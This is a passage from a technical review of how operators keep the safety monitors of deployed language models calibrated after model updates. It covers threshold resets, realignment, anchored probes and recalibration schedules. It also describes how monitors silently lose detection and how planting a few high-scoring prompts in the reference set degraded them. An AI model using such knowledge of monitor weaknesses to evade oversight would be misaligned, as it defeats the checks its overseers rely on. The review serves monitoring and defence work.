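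Leong also ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a sliding window of recent scores from four safety classifiers that read text. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the test raised an alarm after the inputs changed and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 inputs on average. The change was fairly easy to detect because the stream went from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. With a mix of inputs closer to real traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the test on similar traffic.

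Many changes that such a test detects are harmless. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tests whether a model's expected loss has risen too far above its normal level, while limiting the chance of a false alarm.

### Risk control within one response

"Online" monitoring can also mean checking a single response as the model writes it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a separate model to estimate after each step whether the response is safe, and raise an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold $\lambda$. They choose the threshold from finished responses with known labels. For $n$ safe responses and a target false-alarm rate $\epsilon$, they pick the highest $\lambda$ that satisfies

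$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of safe responses that would raise an alarm at any step. With 1,000 safe responses and a 1% target, at most nine may do so. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps it within the target with a stated level of confidence, but it usually needs more data.

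On math problems, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target, and the monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. More complicated sequential tests generally caught more errors but took longer. Detection depended heavily on the signal. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the separate model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the writing model's own token probabilities caught about half.

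The guarantee holds only if the labelled responses come from the same distribution as live ones, so it doesn't detect drift and may fail after a model update. For drift, Schirmer and colleagues point to methods that repeatedly test whether the risk is still acceptable. Some of these methods don't need labels.

### A moved baseline or more misuse?

A rise in alarms can have several causes. The share of requests that raise an alarm is

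$$a=\pi t+(1-\pi)f$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $t$ is the true-positive rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate. The operator sees only $a$, and many combinations of the other three give the same value.

The service with a million benign requests and 100 harmful ones a day normally has 10,075 daily alarms. That number would rise to 20,075 if the false-positive rate doubled to 2%, or if the rate stayed at 1% and harmful requests rose to about 13,400. A control chart or cumulative-sum test on daily alarms would respond identically to both changes.

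Rerunning the fixed benign prompts shows whether a rise in alarms comes from the model and its serving set-up or from the traffic, because the prompts and their labels haven't changed. If twice as many of these prompts now raise an alarm, the model or its serving set-up has moved the baseline. If the count is the same as before, the rise comes from the traffic. The cause could be a harmless new use rather than misuse, so someone also has to read a random sample of the alarms.

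| Cause of the rise | Alarms on fixed benign prompts | Sample of live alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model or serving set-up | More than before | Almost all harmless |
| New harmless use | Same as before | Almost all harmless |
| More misuse | Same as before | Many harmful |

In the example, about half the alarms would be real if misuse had caused the whole rise, compared with fewer than 1 in 200 if the baseline had moved. Reading 20 alarms would be enough to distinguish the two causes. Both can occur together, for example when a new model attracts new users. If the false-positive rate on the fixed prompts rises to 1.5%, the moved baseline accounts for about 5,000 of the 10,000 extra alarms, and the rest come from a change in traffic.

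## Repairing a baseline that has moved

Once a check shows that an update has moved a monitor's baseline, the operator can choose among several repairs. The table lists them roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Repair | What it needs | What it restores | What it can leave broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold re-set | Stored benign prompts | False-positive rate | Ranking |
| Quantile transfer | Unlabelled traffic scored by both models | Share of traffic that raises an alarm | False-positive rate, if the share of harmful traffic changes |
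| New feature means and spreads | The probe's old training prompts | False-positive rate, approximately | Ranking, if the signal has changed direction |
| Realignment | The same prompts run through both models | Ranking | False-positive rate |
| Retraining | Labelled examples | Ranking | The old threshold no longer applies |
| New out-of-distribution baseline | Tens of thousands of benign prompts | Distance from normal | The old threshold may no longer apply |

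The operator must protect the reference set from tampering, because most of these repairs rely on it.

### Re-setting the threshold

The easiest repair is to keep the probe and recompute its threshold from the updated model's scores on benign prompts. This requires running the prompts through the updated model once, with no new labels.

Shire and Kim tested this on the nine comparisons in their first group. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target when they reused the prompts that had set the old threshold, and to between 0.96 and 1.02 times with new prompts. This result was almost guaranteed, because the prompts that set the threshold came from the same pool as those that tested it. The averages also don't show the sampling error in any single re-set threshold, which is as large as for any other threshold set on 1,000 prompts.

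In seven of the nine comparisons, the probe caught about as many harmful prompts as before the update, or more. It caught fewer in the two tests of Mistral 7B v0.1 and its chat version.

| Dataset | Caught before the update | After, with the old threshold | After, with the re-set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 40% | 79% | 35% |
| WildGuardMix | 71% | 89% | 63% |

The AUROC fell by less than 0.006 in both tests, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught at the original false-positive rate still dropped by 5 to 9 percentage points. Resetting the threshold can't recover that loss, because it only moves the cutoff along the updated model's ranking of prompts.

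These nine comparisons don't include the Mistral chat update that halved detection. AUROC fell by only 0.0043 after that update, so a lower threshold would probably recover most of the missed prompts.

With few benign prompts, an operator might prefer to move the threshold using the mean and standard deviation of all the scores:

$$T' = \mu_1 + (T-\mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $T$ is the old threshold, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and updated models. Like the two-moment model, this works only if the update mainly shifts and stretches the scores. Shire and Kim tried it on a different kind of monitor, which scores prompts by their similarity to stored examples. Detection fell almost to zero at most layers of Qwen2.5, while on Mistral the false-positive rate was 3 to 55 times its target.

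### Keeping several thresholds comparable

A service may apply several thresholds to the same score, such as one for blocking a request and a lower one for sending it to a second check. After an update, the operator would have to change each threshold in every system that uses it. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method developed at Cisco that avoids this by converting raw scores to a fixed scale. The method fits a new conversion for each release, so the thresholds can stay the same.

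To fit the conversion, the operator sorts the new model's benign scores and estimates the false-positive rate at each one. With $n$ benign scores, the estimate for the $k$-th highest is

$$\frac{k-0.3175}{n+0.365}$$

which is slightly below the simple share $k/n$. The method then interpolates between these points and converts each false-positive rate to a score on the fixed scale.

| False-positive rate | Score on the fixed scale |
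|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.70 |
| 0.001% | 0.85 |

Between these points, the scale follows the logarithm of the rate. A raw score that 0.3% of benign inputs reach becomes about 0.40, whatever its raw value was in the previous release.

Berlin fitted the conversion to 59,706 benign transactions scored by a credit-card fraud detector and tested it on 139,315 others. For targets from 10% down to 0.1%, the measured false-positive rate was within 2.3% of the target in relative terms. At 0.01%, the relative error was 7.2%, but only 13 benign transactions reached that threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%.

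The test covers only one version of one detector, so it shows that the conversion works on new data from the same source, but it does not show that thresholds stay stable across real updates. It also did not include language-model probes. The conversion should work for them too, because it uses only benign scores, but it becomes inaccurate if benign traffic changes.

Achieving a low false-positive rate reliably requires a lot of data. Berlin estimates that keeping the rate within 25% of its target about 95% of the time takes 6,400 benign examples for a 1% target and 64,000 for a 0.1% target.

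### Quantile transfer

An operator without a reviewed set of benign prompts can use unlabelled traffic to reset the threshold. Quantile transfer finds the share of traffic that reached the old threshold on the old model, then sets the new threshold so that the same share reaches it on the updated model. In Shire and Kim's tests, 1% of the traffic was harmful. When the harmful share stayed the same after the update, the false-positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target.

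Quantile transfer fails when the share of harmful traffic changes. In the earlier bell-curve example, benign scores average 0, harmful scores average 3 and the threshold is 2.326. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 1.74% of all requests raise an alarm. If the harmful share then rises to 5%, quantile transfer raises the threshold to about 3.41 to keep the alarm share at 1.74%. The share of harmful requests detected falls from 75% to 34%, even if the model hasn't changed.

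Shire and Kim measured the same effect on real scores. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. At 25% harmful traffic, they caught 4% to 7%. The monitor therefore becomes less sensitive as misuse becomes more common, and this loss doesn't show up in the alarm rate.

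The operator can avoid this by running the same stored traffic through the old and new models, so that the share of harmful prompts is identical. Comparing last month's traffic on the old model with this month's on the new one is much riskier.

### New feature means and spreads

Many probes standardise each number in the hidden state before weighting it:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i-m_i}{\sigma_i}$$

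Here $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of number $i$ in the probe's training data, $w_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. After an update, the operator can re-estimate $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$ on the new model and keep the weights and threshold.

Changing only the means adds the same constant to every score, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. Changing the standard deviations also changes how much each number contributes to the score, which can alter the ranking. Across Shire and Kim's seven comparisons on Aegis, changing only the means gave about 76% of the benefit of the full repair, though in five of the seven the individual share was too uncertain to estimate.

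The prompts used for re-estimation must have the same mix of harmful and benign examples as the original training data. When Shire and Kim reran their probes' training prompts, half of them harmful, through the updated models, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they used traffic with only 1% harmful prompts, the rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis and 22 and 24 times on WildGuardMix. Using this traffic was worse than not re-estimating in eight of the nine comparisons, and a purely benign set overshot the target in the same way.

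For example, suppose a probe reads a single number with the same distributions as the scores in the quantile-transfer example. In a balanced training set, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.80, so the threshold of 2.326 is 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. In traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 1.04, so a threshold 0.46 standard deviations above the mean falls to about 0.51, and about 31% of benign prompts reach it. Re-estimating the mean and standard deviation causes these false alarms even though the model hasn't changed.

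Even with balanced data, this repair was less accurate than resetting the threshold. It is mainly useful when the update has changed the scale of some numbers much more than others.

### Realignment with a fitted map

When the signal has moved to a different direction, the operator can try to map the new hidden states back to the old model's coordinates. This requires the hidden states of both models for the same prompts, but no labels. A ridge map chooses a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ to minimise

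$$\sum_i\left\lVert h_i^{\text{old}}-(Ah_i^{\text{new}}+c)\right\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_F^2$$

where $h_i^{\text{old}}$ and $h_i^{\text{new}}$ are the two models' hidden states for prompt $i$, and $\lambda$ controls a penalty on large entries in $A$. A Procrustes map instead allows only rotations and reflections around the average, so it can't stretch or shrink the hidden states.

One map can serve every monitor that reads the same layer and token position. For a linear probe, it also adds no computation during use, because

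$$w\cdot(Ah+c)=(A^\top w)\cdot h+w\cdot c$$

and the operator can store $A^\top w$ as the new weights.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cases, 54 for each of the four monitors. In 105 cases, the probe still ranked prompts well enough to need no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, including 51 for the personal-information monitor. The three updates in this test had lowered that monitor's AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the ranking much worse, so the result depended on matching the two models' states correctly.

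Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This was lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. However, the recovery for personal information and harmful requests was nearly complete.

Shire and Kim got a much less encouraging result when they kept the old threshold. They fitted both kinds of map on the stored benign prompts and counted how often the false-positive rate differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5.

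| Updates | Ridge map off target | Procrustes map off target |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second group | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

In six of the nine comparisons in the second group, the update had changed the false-positive rate by less than a factor of 1.5, so the ridge map evidently worsened some thresholds that still worked.

### Why both results can be true

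Duan measured whether harmful prompts scored above benign ones. Shire and Kim also measured how many benign prompts reached the old threshold. A map can restore the ordering of harmful above benign prompts without returning that number to its earlier level.

Suppose realignment recovers the original ranking but shrinks every score to 0.85 times its old value. In the bell-curve example, the AUROC is again 0.983, but at the old threshold the false-positive rate is 0.31% instead of 1%, and the monitor catches 60% of harmful prompts instead of 75%. Lowering the threshold to 1.98 restores both rates.

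Duan also reports that none of the 111 cases needed score calibration, the next repair in the study's sequence. Standard calibration methods preserve the order of the scores, so they can't change the AUROC, and a test based on AUROC can't detect whether a probe needs calibration. The result therefore doesn't show that the old thresholds still worked.

The studies also started from different problems. Duan's 111 probes had lost much of their ranking ability. Shire and Kim's probes had lost almost none, so realignment could barely improve their ranking but could still disturb their scores.

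The ridge map may have done worse because 1,000 prompts cover at most 999 directions, and the map discards any part of a new hidden state that lies outside them. Discarding that part would tend to shrink the scores. But Shire and Kim had predicted how much each map would change the spread of the scores, and their prediction was wrong, so the cause remains uncertain.

With the Procrustes map, the mean and spread of the benign scores explained the remaining change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. An operator who needs realignment should therefore reset the threshold afterwards, using benign prompts that were not used to fit the map. Neither study reports results for the two repairs together.

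### Retraining the probe

Retraining is the most reliable way to restore a probe's ranking. It recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC in Duan's tests, described earlier, and a new probe can use a signal even if no simple map can undo how it moved.

The amount of work retraining takes depends on the labels. If they describe the text, such as whether a request is harmful, the operator can rerun the old training prompts through the updated model and reuse their labels, so retraining takes little more work than realignment. If they describe the model's behaviour, such as whether its answer was deceptive, someone has to label new answers because the updated model may behave differently.

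A new probe also needs a new threshold. Realignment is most useful when the operator has many monitors to repair or when the labelled examples for some of them have been lost.

### Anchored probes

A new release may have more layers or larger hidden states, in which case the old probe's weights no longer fit. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

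$$r_j(x)=\arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_j)\rVert}\right)$$

Here $a_j$ is the $j$-th anchor, and $g(x)$ joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has about 131,000 numbers. With 300 anchors, the method reduces it to 300 angles, whatever the model's size. To move a probe to a new model, the operator runs the anchors through that model once, without labels, and applies the old probe to the new angles.

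Bakker and Louizos trained probes on several models and tested them on others. They chose which probe to transfer by comparing how well each worked on the remaining training models, without using labels from the target model. The table gives average AUROCs for predicting the right answer to two-choice questions (MMLU and TruthfulQA), detecting unsafe completions (BeaverTails and Toxic-chat), and predicting early in a mathematical solution whether it will be correct (MATH).

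| Test | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Using angles reduces a probe's performance only slightly within one model, and a transferred probe can work well on a much larger model. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 on MMLU when applied to one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe transferred from the larger model to the smaller one performed near chance.

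Some failures are harder to anticipate. On GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe for mathematical correctness scored 0.524, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787, so the model's internal states contained information that the transferred probe did not detect. A BeaverTails probe moved from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.429, worse than chance, while one moved the other way scored 0.829. BeaverTails results on newer models were also poor, at 0.630 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B, but these models produced so few unsafe completions that the estimates are very uncertain. An operator therefore needs some labelled examples from the new model to check each transferred probe.

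Anchored probes may also need less repair after smaller updates. In the refusal fine-tuning tests described earlier, their AUROC fell by 0.033 to 0.042 on Qwen2.5 3B and by 0.001 to 0.012 on the 7B version. Each drop was less than half that of ordinary probes. Part of this advantage may come from using six layers together, because anchored probes that used one layer at a time did worse than ordinary ones on the 7B model.

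For these updates, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' hidden states from the original model. If an update only rotated all hidden states, running the anchors through the updated model would restore the old angles exactly. In practice, rerunning the anchors made little difference on the 7B model. On the 3B model, it increased the loss after fine-tuning on 512 examples from about 0.035 to about 0.06.

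None of these tests kept an old threshold, so an operator should expect to set a new one after each transfer. A small drop in AUROC can also accompany a larger loss at a fixed false-positive rate. On MATH, transfer lowered the AUROC by only 0.038, but the share of correct solutions identified at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 49% to 39%.

### Rebuilding an out-of-distribution baseline

Resetting the threshold may not be enough to repair a monitor that measures distance from normal. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ordinary hidden states were centred on (0, 0), with variances of 100 and 1. If an update moves them all by (0, 4) and the monitor keeps the old mean, a typical input scores about 4, so the operator raises the threshold well above 4 to avoid false alarms. A hidden state at (0, 0) is now four standard deviations from the new mean, but it scores 0 and never raises an alarm.

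The operator has to at least re-estimate the mean, which takes relatively little data. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 independent prompts, error in the estimated mean adds only about 4 to an average squared distance of 4,096. The operator can reasonably keep the old covariance matrix if the update has mainly shifted the hidden states, but not if it has rotated or stretched them.

A full refit of the Mahalanobis distance handles those changes too. If an update turns every hidden state $x$ into $Ax+c$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, the new mean is $A\mu+c$ and the new covariance is $A\Sigma A^\top$. The new squared distance is then

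$$(x-\mu)^\top A^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A(x-\mu)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

which equals the old one. With perfect estimates, even the old threshold would still be correct. Real updates are unlikely to be exactly linear, and a good estimate of the covariance takes roughly 80,000 to 100,000 vectors, so the operator should still set a new threshold on separate benign prompts.

The simpler methods that need less data lose part of this protection. Shrinkage and nearest-neighbour distances stay the same when all the hidden states are shifted or rotated together, but change when the states are stretched more in some directions than in others. Rerunning a few known anomalies through the rebuilt monitor can reveal an obvious loss of detection, but it can't show whether the monitor will detect the unknown problems it is meant to find.

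## How often to recalibrate in production

Keeping a baseline current involves re-measuring the false-positive rate, resetting the threshold and retraining the probe. Retraining takes the most work. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

Operators should re-measure after every change, since it takes so little work. The other two jobs can wait until the results show they are needed.

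### Why events should set the schedule

A stored prompt gets the same score every time, apart from rounding, as long as the model and its serving set-up stay the same. Rerunning the stored prompts on the first of each month is therefore informative only if something has changed, and the rerun happens an average of 15 days after the change. On the service with a million benign requests a day, a doubled false-positive rate would cause about 150,000 extra false alarms in those 15 days.

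Some changes, such as an upgrade to the serving software, may go unrecorded. To catch these, the operator can rerun 100 of the stored prompts every day and compare each score with the saved one. A small number of prompts is enough because any difference larger than rounding error means something has changed.

The table gives an action for each kind of event. "Off target" means the false-positive rate on separate benign prompts differs from its target by more than the operator's margin. A factor of 1.5 is a reasonable margin if the operator has about 2,800 prompts to detect it with.

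| Event | First step | Re-set the threshold | Retrain or realign the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Rerun benign prompts and labelled positives before launch | If off target | If detection stays low after the re-set; expect this with a new base model |
| Fine-tune or adapter | Same, starting with monitors that failed last time | If off target | Often |
| Quantization | Same | If off target | Rarely |
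| System prompt or template | Rerun both sets with the new text in place | If off target | If detection stays low |
| Hardware or serving software | Compare scores prompt by prompt and look for invalid values | Rarely | Almost never |
| New product or customer group | Score its traffic without acting on alarms, and review them | If the group's rate is too high | If harmful examples from the group score low |
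| Shift in traffic | Rerun fixed prompts and read a sample of live alarms | After adding recent benign prompts | If a new kind of misuse scores low |

The evidence is strongest for the rows on fine-tuning and quantization. Duan recommends revalidating monitors by default after fine-tuning. With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07 for a large drop in AUROC, fewer than 7% of the quantization results had one, compared with more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. The same combinations of monitor and layer tended to fail under both LoRA and QLoRA, with an overlap of about 0.74, where 1 means identical sets. That is a reason to start revalidation with the monitors that failed last time, though a quite different adapter might damage others.

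The false-positive rate still needs checking after quantization because it can change even if the ranking is stable. Shire and Kim cite a study in which a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at its old threshold after a different form of compression, which sets two of every four weights to zero.

A hardware change is the least worrying trigger for recalibration. When Shire and Kim compared GPUs, the false-positive rate hardly changed, even though the hidden states matched exactly at only one of 17 layers. They tested only one model, so a quick comparison of scores on the old and new hardware is still worthwhile.

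An operator could reset the threshold after every event, since the scores are already available. But the operator would then have to test detection at each new threshold and send it to every system that uses it. Each reset also gives anyone who can edit the reference set another chance to interfere. In four of nine comparisons, Shire and Kim lowered detection by at least 10 percentage points by planting five high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 before a reset. In the other five comparisons, a drop of that size took ten planted prompts.

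### How often models change

Developers' release notes show model changes every few weeks. OpenAI's *Changelog* records eight releases or updates of the alias for ChatGPT's current chat model between 10 February and 7 October 2026. The gaps between them ranged from 13 to 62 days and averaged 34. Google released four stable versions of Gemini Flash between 19 May and 2 September, the last two 20 days apart.

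Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date the company might retire each model. These dates appear to fall one year after release, which would mean 12 release dates in 2026. Five of those dates were for Opus models and fell six to ten weeks apart.

Older models usually stay in service after a release. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active model names, some of which refer to the same underlying model. A developer in that position has to maintain many baselines at once, and each release adds another.

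Providers sometimes change how a model runs without giving it a new name. In February, OpenAI made two models about 40% faster by changing its serving software but not the weights. It also fixed errors in how its models process images, in March and again in September, and after the second fix it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Such a fix can alter the hidden states for prompts with images but not for text-only prompts, so a text-only reference set would not reveal the change.

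These dates show how often events that could shift a baseline occur, but not how long a baseline lasts. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research papers, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published work on production-ready probes in January. Google DeepMind's paper, by Kramár and colleagues, describes how the probes were built but doesn't give a recalibration interval or report how long a threshold stayed accurate in service. Duan and Shire and Kim worked offline with public models, so their results give a failure rate per update, not the number of months a baseline lasts. Without a field measurement, an operator has to estimate that by combining those failure rates with the release dates.

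### An estimate for one year

Suppose a monitored service has twelve updates a year. Most single model lines have fewer new releases than that, but adapters, quantization and new templates also count as updates. In three of the nine updates in Shire and Kim's second group, the false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved. At that rate, the operator would expect four resets a year.

The 95% confidence interval for three out of nine is 12% to 65%, which gives between one and eight re-sets a year. Chance variation from year to year adds to this uncertainty. Even if the true share were exactly a third, most years would have between one and seven re-sets.

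The nine updates also weren't a random sample of the updates a service would go through. Five were steps within post-training, which a developer might never deploy separately, and one of them failed. The other four were public releases, and two failed. At that rate, the estimate rises to six a year. With a 5% target for false positives instead of 1%, only two of the nine failed, which lowers the estimate to less than three a year.

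An operator can use the estimate of four failures in twelve updates to plan staff time, but shouldn't use it to decide when to check, because it doesn't show which updates will fail.

### What a late check costs

Running 1,000 stored prompts once adds about as many requests as a service with a million requests a day receives in a minute and a half. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens would cost $1 per pass, or $12 for twelve checks a year. With prompts of 200,000 tokens, one pass would cost $400.

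If an update doubles the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% and nobody notices for a month, the service gets 300,000 extra false alarms. The cost depends on what an alarm does:

| Response to an alarm | Cost of 300,000 extra false alarms |
|---|---|
| A second model reads the prompt, at the same token price | About $300 |
| A person spends one minute on it | 5,000 hours of work |
| The service blocks the request | 300,000 harmless requests refused |

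When alarms only trigger a second model, the operator can afford a month of doubled false alarms, though this still costs 300 times as much as the check. In the other two cases, the operator can hardly justify skipping the check.

The harm from missed detections is harder to estimate. The Mistral chat update described earlier roughly halved the detection rate. If a service receives 100 harmful requests a day, a drop that large means it misses about 37 more each day, or roughly 1,100 a month, with fewer alarms to prompt an investigation. The operator should therefore base the schedule on the risk of missed attacks, even if false alarms cause it few problems.

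### Checking for gradual change in traffic

Detecting changes in what people ask for requires regular checks with fresh prompts, because the stored prompts reflect past traffic. The operator can draw 1,000 recent requests at random and read only those that raise an alarm, normally about ten. A sample this small rarely contains a harmful request, so nearly all the alarms are false. It still has a good chance of revealing a doubling of the false-alarm rate.

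How often to recalibrate depends on how quickly the traffic changes. In the earlier example based on the main Gemini probe, the false-positive rate is 0.82% when security questions make up 2% of benign traffic. If their share rises by one percentage point a month, the false-positive rate doubles in about 14 months. If their share rises by three points a month, the rate doubles in four to five months. A monthly check would catch either change well before the rate doubled, and a quarterly one might be enough for a stable service.

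Few services grow that smoothly, and their traffic may change in ways that a topic label doesn't capture. The operator can measure the drift by sampling requests from each of the past twelve months and scoring them all with the current model and threshold. Because the model and threshold stay the same, differences between months must come from the requests. If the false-positive rate changes by less than a tenth from one month to the next, a quarterly check is reasonable.

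Dividing the reference set into two parts also helps. A fixed part of perhaps 1,000 prompts shows whether the model has changed. The operator refreshes a larger part with each traffic check to keep the threshold suited to current use. New prompts need the same review as the original ones.

### Pinning a version and running two baselines

An operator can avoid most unexpected model changes by pinning the model, which means requesting a specific version instead of an alias that the provider can point to a new one. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable Gemini model, so a service that uses one can change models without any action by its operator.

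Even a specific model name may not always refer to the same model. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending requests for it to 3.8 Flash. An operator who hosts the weights can identify the model more reliably by recording a hash of the files. Shire and Kim identified every model this way.

Pinning a model version delays recalibration only until that version is retired. Anthropic retired several of its recent models after about 12 to 14 months. The recommended replacement for Opus 4.5 is Opus 5.5, which skips four releases. One large jump may be more likely than several small ones to require a new probe, though none of the studies above compared the two.

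Before a switch, the operator should run the old and new models side by side, each with its own threshold. Sending 1% of one day's traffic through both takes 10,000 extra runs and produces about 100 alarms from each model at a 1% alarm rate. If 70 of those alarms are on the same requests, 60 requests raise an alarm under only one model, and a reviewer can read those in an hour or two. The review could show that the new baseline flags a group such as security researchers more often, which equal alarm rates could hide.

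Each model version needs its own threshold. During a gradual launch, some users get the old model while others get the new one, and a shared threshold would be wrong for one of the models. Keeping the old model and its threshold also lets the operator roll back quickly.

The time available for this comparison depends on how much notice the provider gives before retiring a model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and at least three for chat variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google gave 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, after which the old name pointed to its successor.

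### Records to keep

For each event, the operator should record what changed and when, the false-positive rate before and after, and the number of prompts behind each figure. The entry should also include the detection rate for each kind of harm, the old and new thresholds, and who approved the decision. If the operator also records when each threshold was in force, an investigator can later work out why the monitor did or didn't flag a particular request.

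Such records can easily end up with gaps. In four of their 18 comparisons, Shire and Kim had no extraction record for some of the stored inputs, so they relied on a later note to establish that both models had run on the same type of GPU. They also couldn't test one pair of models on XSTest because they no longer had one of the models stored when they added that test. An operator should keep the old weights until every comparison is finished.

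As the log grows, the operator can gradually replace the three-in-nine figure with their own failure rate. If four of the first twelve updates fail, the 95% interval is still wide, at 14% to 61%, but it describes the operator's own model and probes.

### When only the provider can see the hidden states

A company that uses a model through a provider's API usually can't read its hidden states. Customers using GPT-6 Astra can't even get the log probabilities of its output tokens. The provider therefore has to re-measure the baseline, and it should do so before it points an alias to a new model version or reroutes requests, because customers may not know anything has changed. It makes sense for one named person to be able to delay a release until the results are in.

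Recalibrating after fine-tuning is awkward because the customer changes the model but the provider has the probe. The provider could run the stored prompts automatically at the end of each fine-tuning job. Customer fine-tuning should become less common at OpenAI, which will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until their base models are retired.

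Customers can still watch for false alarms that block requests. A customer could keep 300 of its own harmless prompts and resend them after each announced change. If none triggers a block, the false-alarm rate for such prompts is probably below 1%. OpenAI also provides a dashboard of blocked requests, where customers can check whether blocks have increased among their own users.

A customer has no comparable way to find missed attacks. Sending harmful test prompts could get its account flagged, and a harmful request that gets an answer looks like any other completed request. The customer can ask the provider for the date of the last check, the false-positive rate on traffic like its own, and the detection rate on labelled examples.

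The answer may also depend on where the customer bought access. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Anthropic's service set their own retirement dates, so Anthropic's don't apply there. Customers on those platforms should find out which company runs the monitor, since Anthropic and the platform may change the model or its serving software on different days.
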